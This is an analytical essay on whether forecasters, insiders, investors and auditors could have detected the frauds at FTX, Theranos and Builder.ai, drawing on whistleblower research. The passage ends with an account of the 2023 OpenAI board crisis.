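Donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, according to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. Its author, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, argues that this much money should by now have produced results people can point to, as it has in malaria prevention or farm animal welfare. The author attributes the continued funding to a culture in which forecasting is an enjoyable game that feels like work. If forecasting were valuable, the author adds, organisations would be paying teams to forecast particular questions, and donors would not be putting most of the money into platforms and tools.

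The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars, replied that its work has informed important decisions, including some at government agencies and AI companies. Most of the details are confidential. The chief executive compared forecasting with think-tank research, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure, and argued that the billions of dollars spent on AI policy justify spending a small amount on better estimates of what AI will do. Critics answered that a citation or a meeting doesn't show that a decision improved, and that most of the defence depends on AI.

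An older complaint closely fits the FTX case. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* doubted that a well-funded tournament on AI progress would influence anyone, and noted that each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters. The FTX question drew only slightly more, at 39. FTX's foundation had called itself a great fan of prediction markets, so the problem was not a lack of enthusiasm or money.

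The case for prediction markets is stronger once a crisis has begun. While FTX was collapsing, Nathan Young collected market forecasts, including a 15% chance that the Future Fund would spend more than $300 million in 2023. A charity waiting for a promised grant could use that number the same day. Before the collapse, a charity expecting $1 million from FTX would have faced an expected loss of $20,000 if the forecast chance of collapse was 2%, and $100,000 if it was 10%. At 10%, finding another donor would have been worth the effort.

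The sceptics seem right that general spending on platforms has done little to warn anyone about failing institutions. A cheaper experiment would be to pay a small team to forecast a dozen labs, suppliers and funders every month, with questions that stay open until the deadline and cover loss of service as well as bankruptcy. Such a team could at least have reacted when Celsius and Voyager failed. To judge FTX far more likely to fail than its rivals, it would also have needed information from someone who knew what was happening to customers' money.

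## What insiders, investors and grantees knew before FTX collapsed

Long before November 2022, several people complained about how FTX and its sister company, Alameda Research, handled money. Most of these complaints were private, and the Metaculus forecasters who thought a default very unlikely probably never heard them.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, founded Alameda in autumn 2017. They planned to trade cryptocurrencies and give half the profits to effective altruist causes. Bankman-Fried started FTX in spring 2019 while still running Alameda. FTX held its customers' money and told investors that Alameda traded there on the same terms as everyone else.

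FTX customers often deposited dollars into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of a shell company called North Dimension. FTX added the deposits to the customers' balances on its website, while Alameda kept the cash. Executives later backdated a contract to make Alameda look like FTX's official payment agent.

Alameda's trading account was also exempt from the rule that FTX's software automatically sold a trader's holdings if their losses grew too large. Alameda could therefore keep withdrawing money that belonged to other customers. *Market structure of cryptoasset exchanges* (Skavysh, Sharples and colleagues, 2024) puts the total that FTX misappropriated at about $8.7 billion.

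Alameda also borrowed heavily from outside lenders, using FTX's token, FTT, as collateral. Cleary (2024) reviewed the evidence for the bankruptcy court in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*. Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda, testified that Alameda got 60% to 70% of the first FTT for free and that loans became easier to get once the tokens were on its balance sheet. A week before FTT went on sale in 2019, Bankman-Fried calculated that a price of $2.50 instead of $1.50 would add $200 million to Alameda's net value. FTT was weak collateral because its price depended on confidence in FTX, so it would lose value just when FTX's customers wanted their money back.

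| November 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2nd | The news site CoinDesk reports on a leaked Alameda balance sheet |
| 6th | Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, says it will sell its FTT; Ellison offers to buy it all at $22 a token |
| 8th | Withdrawals reach $6 billion in 72 hours; Binance agrees in principle to buy FTX's non-US business; FTX halts crypto withdrawals, with FTT at about $4 |
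| 9th | Binance abandons the purchase, citing reports of mishandled customer money |
| 11th | FTX and many related companies file for bankruptcy |

Alameda's balance sheet listed $14.6 billion of assets, including $5.8 billion of FTT. All the FTT in circulation was worth only about $5.1 billion, so Alameda could never have sold its tokens for $5.8 billion. At $4 a token, they were worth under $1 billion.

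Binance had a large block of FTT to sell because FTX had paid partly in the token when it bought out Binance's stake in 2021. A forum thread that Nathan Young started during the run quoted Bloomberg's estimate that Bankman-Fried's fortune fell from $15.6 billion to about $1 billion in a day. The FTX Future Fund's grants depended on that fortune.

### The staff who left Alameda in 2018

Alameda nearly broke up in its first year. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* gives the fullest account of what the people who left alleged. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda software engineer, recalled that the firm did not know how much money it had and lacked a clear record of its trades. Others believed that Bankman-Fried had promised to keep only 40% of the company and then registered himself as its sole owner.

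In early April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he stayed. In their planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused, and the four left, along with roughly half of the 30 employees.

Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Nick Beckstead. People familiar with those conversations told TIME that the leaders played the warnings down as a typical start-up quarrel. Some leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019, and one person recalled an internal investigation that year, conducted partly by MacAskill. By 2022 Beckstead was running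 the Future Fund, which gave away more than $160 million in under nine months.

*Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, written by one of the people who quit, disputes parts of this account. The writer thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive and agreed that the accounting was poor. But the writer also said that Bankman-Fried had not objected when they advised candidates against joining, that the severance agreement did not forbid criticism, and that Alameda even paid out on an unwritten promise of a share in the company. By contrast, TIME reported another critic's claim that Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy him.

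The 2018 complaints were evidence about Bankman-Fried's honesty and record-keeping. They could not have been about stealing from FTX's customers, because FTX did not exist yet. None of the people who complained told TIME they had foreseen a fraud on this scale. One of the more alarming details was that Alameda kept all its money in one pool. This is normal for a firm that trades its own money, but it became dangerous when the same people began to hold customers' deposits.

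### Complaints inside FTX

Later complaints were closer to the eventual fraud. FTX agreed to pay more than $25 million to seven people who alleged misconduct, according to Cleary's report. Investigators working for the bankrupt company concluded that FTX's lawyers had not properly looked into the allegations. The table shows the five staff complaints that Cleary describes in most detail.

| Who complained | Main allegation | What followed |
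|---|---|---|
| FTX.US employee | Market manipulation and insider trading | $1.8 million, after less than two months on a $200,000 salary |
| Alameda lawyer | Handling customer money without a licence | Dismissal and $2 million, after less than three months' work |
| FTX.US compliance employee | Weak controls on money laundering | Dismissal and about three years' salary |
| FTX.US executive | Misleading regulators and investors | Resignation in September 2022 and more than $16 million |
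| Fifth complainant | Mixing customer funds | Settlement talks, but no deal until after the bankruptcy |

After the first of these settlements, FTX signed a five-year contract with the complainant's law firm for more than $200,000 a month. The firm had produced one three-page memorandum by the time FTX went bankrupt. In 2019 an outside lawyer had sued FTX, alleging money laundering and market manipulation. FTX paid more than $3 million to settle the claims and hire the lawyer, and investigators found no evidence that the lawyer did any legal work in return.

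The fifth complaint stands out because it alleged something close to what was happening, but a reader at the time would have struggled to judge it. The complaint also made several other allegations, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later determined that the company had dismissed the complainant for inappropriate conduct.

Few people inside FTX seem to have understood the whole scheme. Ryne Miller, the general counsel of FTX.US, learned in the summer of 2022 that Alameda was exempt from automatic selling, and Can Sun, the general counsel of FTX's main company, learned this in August or September. Sun testified that he did not know the exemption let Alameda take customers' money until another executive told him on 7 November, the day before FTX halted withdrawals. Investigators found no evidence that Miller knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023), who worked on a separate investigation for the charity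 Effective Ventures, noted that three executives who pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

### What investors checked

FTX raised about $2 billion from investors. Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, invested about $200 million, and SoftBank and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan each invested about $100 million.

After the collapse, Sequoia told its investors that it researched every investment rigorously. It pointed out that in 2021 FTX had about $1 billion of revenue and more than $250 million of operating income. Those figures were a reason to think the exchange was a good business, but no one could tell from them where customers' deposits were.

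Matt Huang of the investment firm Paradigm, which lost about $278 million, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that his firm had asked about Alameda. FTX replied that Alameda got no special treatment. Huang also worried that FTX had no proper board of directors, but Paradigm invested anyway. The firm had asked the right question but relied on the answer from FTX, which had a motive to hide the truth. Bank statements would have been harder to fake, although they can be forged too.

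### Auditors, regulators and the press

Auditors had a better chance of finding the missing money. The firm that audited FTX's main company identified the separation of customer assets as a significant fraud risk. But it did not investigate many unusual transactions that would have exposed the problem, and it accepted Bankman-Fried's word that Alameda owed FTX $1.2 billion. The auditor of FTX.US completed only one of the four tests it had planned of the more than $200 million that the exchange owed customers, but still gave the company clean audit opinions. It later drafted letters about serious weaknesses in FTX.US's internal controls, and FTX.US dismissed it in September 2022.

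A clean audit opinion also covered less than many people assumed. Commenters on the former Alameda employee's post pointed out that US law does not generally require private companies to have their internal controls audited. FTX's main accountants kept the books in QuickBooks, a small-business program that could not reliably track billions of dollars in cash and cryptocurrency.

In August 2022 the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publicly told FTX.US to stop implying that the government insured customers' money. In September the UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned that FTX was serving British customers without authorisation. Either warning might have made a careful customer wary, but neither was about missing deposits.

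The press had some damaging material too. An August 2021 article described a recording of Daniel Friedberg, the chief compliance officer of FTX.US, made years before he joined. In it, he apparently discussed how the owners of an online poker site could hide the source of cheating and limit refunds to players. The 2018 dispute at Alameda got little coverage until after the collapse, when Semafor published *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* and TIME followed with an investigation.

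### The forecaster who lowered the estimate

In November 2021, a forecaster in the effective altruism movement privately logged a 10% yearly chance that FTX customers would lose funds. The forecaster lowered the estimate to 5% in March 2022, which was still well above the Metaculus forecast at the time. The forecaster was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud.

The forecaster later gave three reasons for becoming less worried: FTX had survived a fall in crypto prices, Sequoia had invested, and FTX had passed an audit. Sequoia and the auditors both relied on what FTX told them, so their approval added little independent evidence. FTX's survival was better evidence, but an exchange that can secretly use customers' deposits will also survive for a while. In June 2022, when Alameda's lenders asked for their money back, Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' money.

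The forecaster's memory was unreliable too. After the collapse, they first recalled predicting losses for investors and the Future Fund but not for customers, and corrected this after checking the log. Most people who now describe what they suspected about FTX have no log to check their memories against.

### Effective altruist leaders and grantees

In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill (2022) wrote that FTX's leaders had more likely than not used customer deposits to bail out Alameda, and that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and felt betrayed. A reader asked in the comments what checks MacAskill had done before agreeing to advise the Future Fund, and whether he had known about the 2018 dispute.

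At least three people personally warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, according to TIME. MacAskill later described the 2018 split at Alameda Research as a management dispute that he heard about afterwards, with claims on both sides. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible investor. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a profitable investment, and that he himself only wanted to let the two men talk.

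MacAskill also explained why he had said little in public for more than a year. His lawyers had advised him not to speak. He had a post ready by March 2023, but the law firm Mintz was then conducting an investigation for Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Mintz feared that his account would influence other witnesses, and he recalled that the firm might have resigned if he had published it.

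*EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* reports that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the criminal fraud, after dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents. That answers the most serious accusation, but Effective Ventures did not publish the details. Its leaders could still have had good reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried without knowing of a crime.

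*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* makes this criticism and cites a message in a private Slack channel for the movement's leaders. The New Yorker quoted the message, which warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was "very bad" in some circles and might get much worse. The UK's Charity Commission was satisfied that the trustees of Effective Ventures had acted quickly to protect its assets after the collapse, but that finding does not address how they had treated earlier warnings.

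Ordinary grantees knew much less. Some had heard that half of Alameda's staff had left at once, or that Bankman-Fried and Ellison had been dating. Many believed the popular story that he drove an old car and slept on a beanbag, and learned only later about a $40 million property in the Bahamas. One member of the movement was suspicious enough to open a prediction market and investigate a little, but did not see what else to do.

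### Could anyone have predicted it?

The private forecaster's estimate of 5% to 10% shows that a loss of customers' money was foreseeable as a risk, even if nobody outside FTX could have described how it would happen. The best evidence that the collapse was unforeseeable is that it surprised many well-placed people, including FTX employees who kept much of their savings on the exchange and professional traders who left their capital there.

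A related argument is that charities could hardly have caught what professional investors missed. A member of the effective altruism movement, whose salary FTX may have partly funded, replied that the charities had much more to lose. A venture capital fund expects many of its investments to fail, and it can miss a good investment by spending too long on checks. Its worst case with FTX was losing its investment and suffering some embarrassment. The movement was counting on FTX for a much larger share of its money and had lent FTX its reputation, so its losses could exceed whatever it had put in. It could have hired outside investigators, but nobody was responsible for doing so. The writer was not certain that more checks would have prevented the abuse.

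Other members added that the movement had advantages over investors, including years of contact with Bankman-Fried and access to people who had left Alameda. The most serious objection is that FTX's employees and traders also had a lot to lose, yet most of them noticed nothing. Having more at stake evidently does not make people better at detecting fraud, but it does justify spending more on checks and on protection in case the checks fail.

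Insiders' private complaints would have helped forecasters much more than the public signs that some people think made the danger plain. Those people usually mention that FTX was young, based in the Bahamas, very profitable and in the crypto business, but many crypto firms that did not steal from customers had some of these features. Past exchange closures give a rough estimate of 3.6% for the yearly chance that a large exchange loses customers' money and closes. If a set of public signs is twice as common among exchanges that will fail this way as among the others, seeing those signs raises the chance to only 7%. If an insider's complaint about mixed customer funds is ten times as common among the failing exchanges, it raises the chance to 27%. Both ratios are guesses.

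The third explanation, that people knew important things but had no way to pass them on, fits the record best, although several channels did exist. People who left Alameda spoke to leaders of the effective altruism movement, and FTX employees complained to the company's lawyers. But those leaders had a friendship with Bankman-Fried to protect, and later a large source of grants, and the lawyers worked for the company that the complaints were about. One early Alameda employee told TIME that people kept quiet because they wanted careers in effective altruist organisations.

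No single piece of information proved fraud, and nobody had all the pieces. The auditors knew about Alameda's $1.2 billion debt, a complainant alleged that customer funds were mixed, and two lawyers knew about the trading exemption. An investigator with all three would have had good reason to ask where the customers' money was.

The former Alameda employee who disputed parts of TIME's account concluded that organisations should check major donors by default, without waiting for enough warning signs to accumulate. They would then not have to decide whose complaint to believe. Another member of the movement warned that donors who feel mistrusted may take their money elsewhere, which is a loss when most donors are honest. The loss would be smaller if every large donor faced the same checks, such as questions about where the money comes from and interviews with former colleagues. Interviews would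 have turned up the 2018 complaints, and a charity that heard them could have taken FTX's grants without planning several years of spending around them.

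## Theranos and the research on who detects fraud

FTX's customers lost their money within days of the first public doubts. Theranos, a private blood-testing company in California, survived almost seven years of private doubts. Trial evidence and journalism show who raised those doubts and whom they told.

### What Theranos claimed and what its machines did

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and from 2009 ran it with Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner. They told investors they had one small machine that could run any test a conventional laboratory offered, using a few drops of blood from a finger and with greater accuracy. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion.

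Theranos's machine, the Edison, only ever ran 12 types of test, according to *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeal ruling that upheld Holmes's and Balwani's fraud convictions. Theranos ran its other tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. When important visitors came for a demonstration, staff took their blood and let them believe that a Theranos device in the room was analysing it. The device was running a program that did nothing, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.

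Theranos's finances were also far from what it told investors. It had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $149 million over the two years. In November 2013 it had $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week, which left it about two months of cash. Holmes and Balwani nevertheless told one investor that the US Department of Defense had brought in $200 million of revenue. They raised more than $700 million, according to *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), published by the SEC, the US regulator of investment markets.

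### The order in which doubt surfaced

The *Wall Street Journal* published the first damaging investigation of Theranos in October 2015. The table shows how much earlier other people had noticed something wrong.

| When | Who | What they saw | Whom they told | Time before the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Drug companies' scientists | Unconvincing results, evasive answers | Holmes | Over 6 years |
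| 2010 | Walgreens' laboratory consultant | No access to the laboratory | Walgreens executives | 5 years |
| April 2014 | Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung | Edisons failing quality checks | Holmes, Balwani and a director | 18 months |
| February 2015 | John Ioannidis | No peer-reviewed evidence | Readers of a medical journal | 8 months |
| September 2015 | Erika Cheung | The same failures | The federal laboratory regulator | 1 month |

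Experts at Theranos's partner companies had the earliest good evidence of problems. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), a Pfizer scientist found a Theranos report "not believable", Pfizer told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device, and Schering-Plough's reviewer found Holmes "cagey". Neither company had much reason to tell anyone else, since it could stop working with Theranos.

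Holmes then used the drug companies' names to win a bigger partner. In April 2010 she sent the pharmacy chain Walgreens three favourable reports to which she had added the logos of Pfizer, Schering-Plough and GlaxoSmithKline, and described them as the companies' own independent reviews. A call from Walgreens to Pfizer's reviewer would have exposed this. Walgreens did hire a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, but Theranos refused to show him its laboratory and later had him excluded from calls. Walgreens went ahead, partly because its executives feared losing the deal to its rival CVS, and began offering the tests in its stores in 2013.

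Shultz and Cheung, both recent graduates, worked in the company's laboratories. They saw Edisons fail quality checks and colleagues discard inconvenient results. Shultz also used a false name to ask New York State's laboratory regulators about a way of handling the samples that regulators send to test a laboratory's accuracy. An official replied that it was a form of cheating. In April 2014, Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied scornfully, and both employees left that month. Shultz then told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State and a Theranos director, who sided with Holmes.

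Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for work on unreliable medical research, needed no inside information to question Theranos. In February 2015 he pointed out in the medical journal *JAMA* that the company had become enormously valuable without publishing its evidence for other scientists to check, which he called "stealth research". *Metabolic profiling* (2016), a review of blood-chemistry methods, summarises his worry that secrecy leaves nobody sure which evidence to trust. It adds that many companies in metabolic profiling, a field close to Theranos's, had made peer-reviewed papers part of their business strategy, so a blood-testing company could publish and still make money. However, *Voice is the New Blood* (2025), a study of health companies' websites, cites a finding that publishing does not affect start-ups' valuations.

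His article showed only that evidence was missing. Around the same time, John Carreyrou, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, got a tip from a pathologist who blogged, then found former employees who could describe what the machines did. The most important was Adam Rosendorff, who had directed the laboratory until late 2014. Carreyrou's article appeared on 15 October 2015, after about eight months of work.

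Cheung had written to the federal laboratory regulator a few weeks earlier, and inspectors arrived within days. They found that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The regulator published its findings in January 2016 and revoked the laboratory's licence in July. Theranos closed its laboratories that autumn and dissolved in 2018. The employees had held the same evidence since April 2014, and it led to action once it reached a regulator with the power to enter the laboratory.

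### What delayed the outcome

Secrecy kept each witness from learning what the others knew. Walgreens did not know what Pfizer's scientists thought, and investors did not know that Walgreens was cutting the number of stores that would offer the tests. Six investors named in the trial evidence bought shares in late 2013 and 2014, at least four years after the drug companies lost interest.

Theranos's prominent board made outsiders less inclined to check the company's claims. In 2014 it included George Shultz, Henry Kissinger and the retired general James Mattis. Few directors knew anything about blood tests, and the board had little formal power because Holmes held majority voting control until the SEC made her give it up.

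Theranos also used lawyers against the people who talked. In 2015 its lawyers confronted Tyler Shultz at his grandfather's house, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Cheung received a threatening letter at an address that hardly anyone knew. Such threats make it riskier to speak out, but here they failed. Shultz refused to sign what the lawyers wanted, and the newspaper published even though its owner, Rupert Murdoch, had invested about $125 million in Theranos.

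### Who exposes fraud at large companies

One case cannot show whether young laboratory workers and reporters usually expose frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those against small companies and those that were dismissed or settled for small amounts. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find who first exposed the problem.

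The companies themselves revealed about a third of the cases, often under new managers or in a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues divided the other 152 as follows.

| Who exposed it | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
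| Shareholders | 3% |

Banks exposed none of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. When they gave more weight to frauds with bigger fines and settlements, journalists' share of the detections rose to 24%, probably because a reporter gains most from a big story.

Most of these people have poor incentives to expose fraud. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company fired them, forced them out or changed their jobs. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors who missed one. Financial rewards do encourage reporting. US law lets a person who reports fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays many of the bills in health care, where employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

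Journalists often get their scoops from employees. Dyck and colleagues credited the press with exposing a fraud only if the article did not attribute its information to someone else. By that rule, Theranos would count as a fraud exposed by employees, because Carreyrou's article relied on former employees.

### How much fraud stays hidden

The 216 cases include only frauds that somebody caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies and collapsed after its client Enron did. New auditors, reporters and short sellers then searched the accounts of Andersen's other clients unusually hard.

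Suppose Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and the search caught every fraud among them. Then

chance of detection in normal times = frauds exposed at other companies / frauds exposed at Andersen clients

with both counts expressed as a share of the companies in the group. If searchers exposed frauds at 3% of Andersen's clients and 1% of other companies, people normally catch one fraud in three. The real estimate is also about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. If the search missed some frauds, more stay hidden than that. If Andersen had attracted dishonest clients, fewer do, but Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of it.

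They concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. That figure includes much more than frauds like Theranos, because the definition covers any seriously misleading statement to investors, including silence about a price-fixing scheme. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, with no finding of guilt. Most of these companies survive, since only 0.3% to 1% of listed companies go bankrupt in a year.

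### Short sellers, and companies that have none

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they can profit from discovering a fraud. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, examined companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their accounts. The number of shares sold short rose steadily above its expected level over the 19 months before the misstatements became public, and rose most in the worst cases. Where short selling was heavier, the misstatements were discovered sooner and share prices were less inflated until then.

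Short sellers cannot bet against a company whose shares are not traded, and few analysts write about one. Together, those two groups exposed more than a quarter of the fraud cases that companies did not reveal themselves. A private company's valuation also reflects only the views of people who want to buy. Pfizer's scientists thought Theranos's evidence was poor, but their opinion could not lower its $9 billion valuation, because an investor who agreed with them could only decline to invest. That left employees, journalists, auditors and the industry regulator to detect the fraud, and all but the auditors helped expose it.

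iLearningEngines, which sold AI software to businesses, shows what a stock market listing can add. Its founder started it in 2010, and its shares began trading in April 2024. Four months later the short seller Hindenburg Research accused it of inventing revenue, and it was bankrupt before the end of the year. Prosecutors charged its former chief executive and finance chief in April 2026 with fabricating "virtually all" of its customers and revenue, as described in Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026). The charges describe a scheme that lasted several years, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), and lenders were among the alleged victims.

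Short sellers can now bet against Anthropic, but not against private labs such as OpenAI. Regulators also don't routinely inspect AI labs the way US inspectors check blood-testing laboratories, so if a private lab committed fraud, its employees, its investors or reporters would probably be the ones to expose it.

### A checklist and its false alarms

The Theranos evidence suggests six warning signs. Each has a plausible link to fraud, but honest companies show most of them too.

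| Warning sign | Company that showed it without a known fraud |
|---|---|
| No outsider has tested the main product freely | Moderna in 2016; Magic Leap before 2018 |
| Senior technical staff keep leaving | Moderna in 2016 |
| The founder can outvote everyone else | Meta; WeWork in 2019 |
| The company uses lawyers against people who publish its secrets | Apple, which sued the website Think Secret in 2005 |
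| No customer or partner confirms the revenue | Many young private companies |
| The company turns away a partner's experts | No clear example |

Moderna was a false alarm. By 2016 it had raised more than $1 billion to develop drugs from messenger RNA, had published very little about how well they worked in people, and had lost several research leaders. Critics compared it with Theranos. Four years later its Covid-19 vaccine was about 94% effective in a large trial. One difference between the companies was that AstraZeneca and Merck had examined Moderna's technology and paid for access to it, whereas Pfizer had examined Theranos's and turned it down.

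Magic Leap and WeWork failed their investors without a fraud case. Magic Leap showed its augmented-reality headset mainly to people who had signed secrecy agreements, and then sold few headsets. WeWork, the office-rental company, went bankrupt in 2023, and its weaknesses were visible in its published accounts. The checklist can't predict this kind of failure because it doesn't measure whether a business makes money.

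The evidence for legal threats as a warning sign is somewhat better. In a sample of 266 listed companies that had threatened, accused or taken action against short sellers, the shares trailed the market by about 2% a month over the following year. That suggests the short sellers were often right that the shares were overpriced, though a company can be overpriced without committing fraud.

A rule that flags any company with at least one sign would flag all five companies named in the table. A rule that requires three signs would flag Theranos, which had all six, but the table gives no reason to flag any of the five. This comparison makes the checklist look better than it is, because the checklist was built from Theranos and people look harder for warning signs at a company they know to be fraudulent.

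As with the bankruptcy models, even a good rule produces mostly false alarms when serious fraud is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 start-ups are serious frauds. If the one-sign rule catches all 10 and also flags half of the honest companies, it flags 505 companies, of which 2% are frauds. If the three-sign rule catches 8 and flags 5% of the honest companies, it flags about 58, of which 14% are frauds. The rates in this example are guesses, but formulas that look for suspicious patterns in company accounts also produce mostly false alarms in real data. Two widely used ones flagged about 60% and 40% of large US companies between 1998 and 2000. If 10% of those companies were committing fraud and the formulas had caught every one, about five in six of the first formula's flags and three in four of the second's would have been false alarms.

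So the signs are useful for deciding where to make a quick check. Phoning a scientist who tested the product for a former partner takes an hour and would have been enough for Theranos.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company, promised to use AI to make building an app "as easy as ordering pizza", and raised more than $500 million from backers including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to TechInformed. It collapsed in May 2025. The company had openly offered human developers alongside its software, contrary to a story that spread after the collapse that its AI had secretly been hundreds of Indian engineers. But in 2019, when the company was named Engineer.ai, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that people did much of the work it credited to AI, and a former executive had made a similar claim in a lawsuit.

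Overstated revenue brought down Builder.ai. The company told lenders to expect $220 million of sales for 2024 and later put the figure at about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). It also cut its 2023 figure from $180 million to around $45 million, according to DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*. Part of the gap may have come from round-tripping, in which two companies bill each other for similar amounts so that both appear to have sales. DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping* describes an allegation that Builder.ai did this with VerSe, an Indian media company, from 2021 to 2024, and that neither company supplied anything. VerSe's co-founder called the claims baseless.

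People with a financial stake in Builder.ai found the problem with its sales. Investors came to suspect its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, of inflating them and pushed him out in early 2025, and an internal investigation under the new chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, found the doubtful sales. Viola Credit, which had lent $50 million in 2023, then took $37 million from the company's accounts and left it with $5 million that it could not freely spend, as Mukherjee reported in the American Bazaar. Ratia blamed the creditors for the collapse, according to Sifted. They did determine when it happened, but a company that had sold a quarter of what it claimed was unlikely to last long.

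Prosecutors asked for documents only after the press had reported Builder.ai's change of leadership and money trouble, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). By Dyck and colleagues' method, Builder.ai would probably count among the third of cases that companies reveal themselves. Whistleblowers may have alleged overstated income in March 2024, 14 months before the collapse, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for this.

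A rule that required three signs from the checklist would have missed Builder.ai. Customers could buy and use the product, and an outsider in 2024 could have seen only unconfirmed revenue and the former executive's lawsuit, which is at most a weak version of the sign about staff. Asking customers to confirm their payments might also have failed, because a round-tripping partner can truthfully say that it paid. The better check is to compare what each big customer pays a company with what the company pays back.

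Checking for circular revenue is more useful for frontier labs than the checks drawn from Theranos. Anyone can test a lab's models, so a lab could not hide a useless product for years. But labs buy computing power from companies that also invest in them and sell their models, as Anthropic does from Amazon. Unlike the alleged dealings of Builder.ai and VerSe, these arrangements are public and the computing power is real. They still make it hard to tell how much of the industry's revenue would remain if the investment stopped.

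## Board crises and government orders at AI labs

Three of the worst shocks at frontier labs so far had little to do with money, and nobody could have predicted them from the labs' financial accounts. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk in February 2026, and in June a government order took Anthropic's newest models offline three days after their launch.

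### OpenAI's five days without Sam Altman

In 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Four members dismissed Sam Altman: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

In public, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner gave a fuller account in a 2024 interview, which Fortune (2024) reported. She said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for every concern, and that after years of this the four directors who fired him could no longer believe him. The quarrel came to a head after Toner co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

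Sutskever described his part under oath in October 2025. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. When the outside directors asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing message because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from one colleague, the technology chief Mira Murati. Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people involved, and he testified that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters.

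Outsiders knew almost nothing about the conflicts on OpenAI's board before it dismissed Altman. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes press reports, published after the dismissal, that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill empty seats. The reports also said that the researchers who left to found Anthropic had first tried to get the board to push Altman out.

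| November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17th | The board dismisses Altman on a video call and makes Murati interim chief executive; Brockman resigns |
| Weekend | Directors discuss a merger with Anthropic; on Sunday they appoint Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, in Murati's place |
| Monday 20th | Altman has agreed to join Microsoft; nearly all of OpenAI's 700-plus staff threaten to quit |
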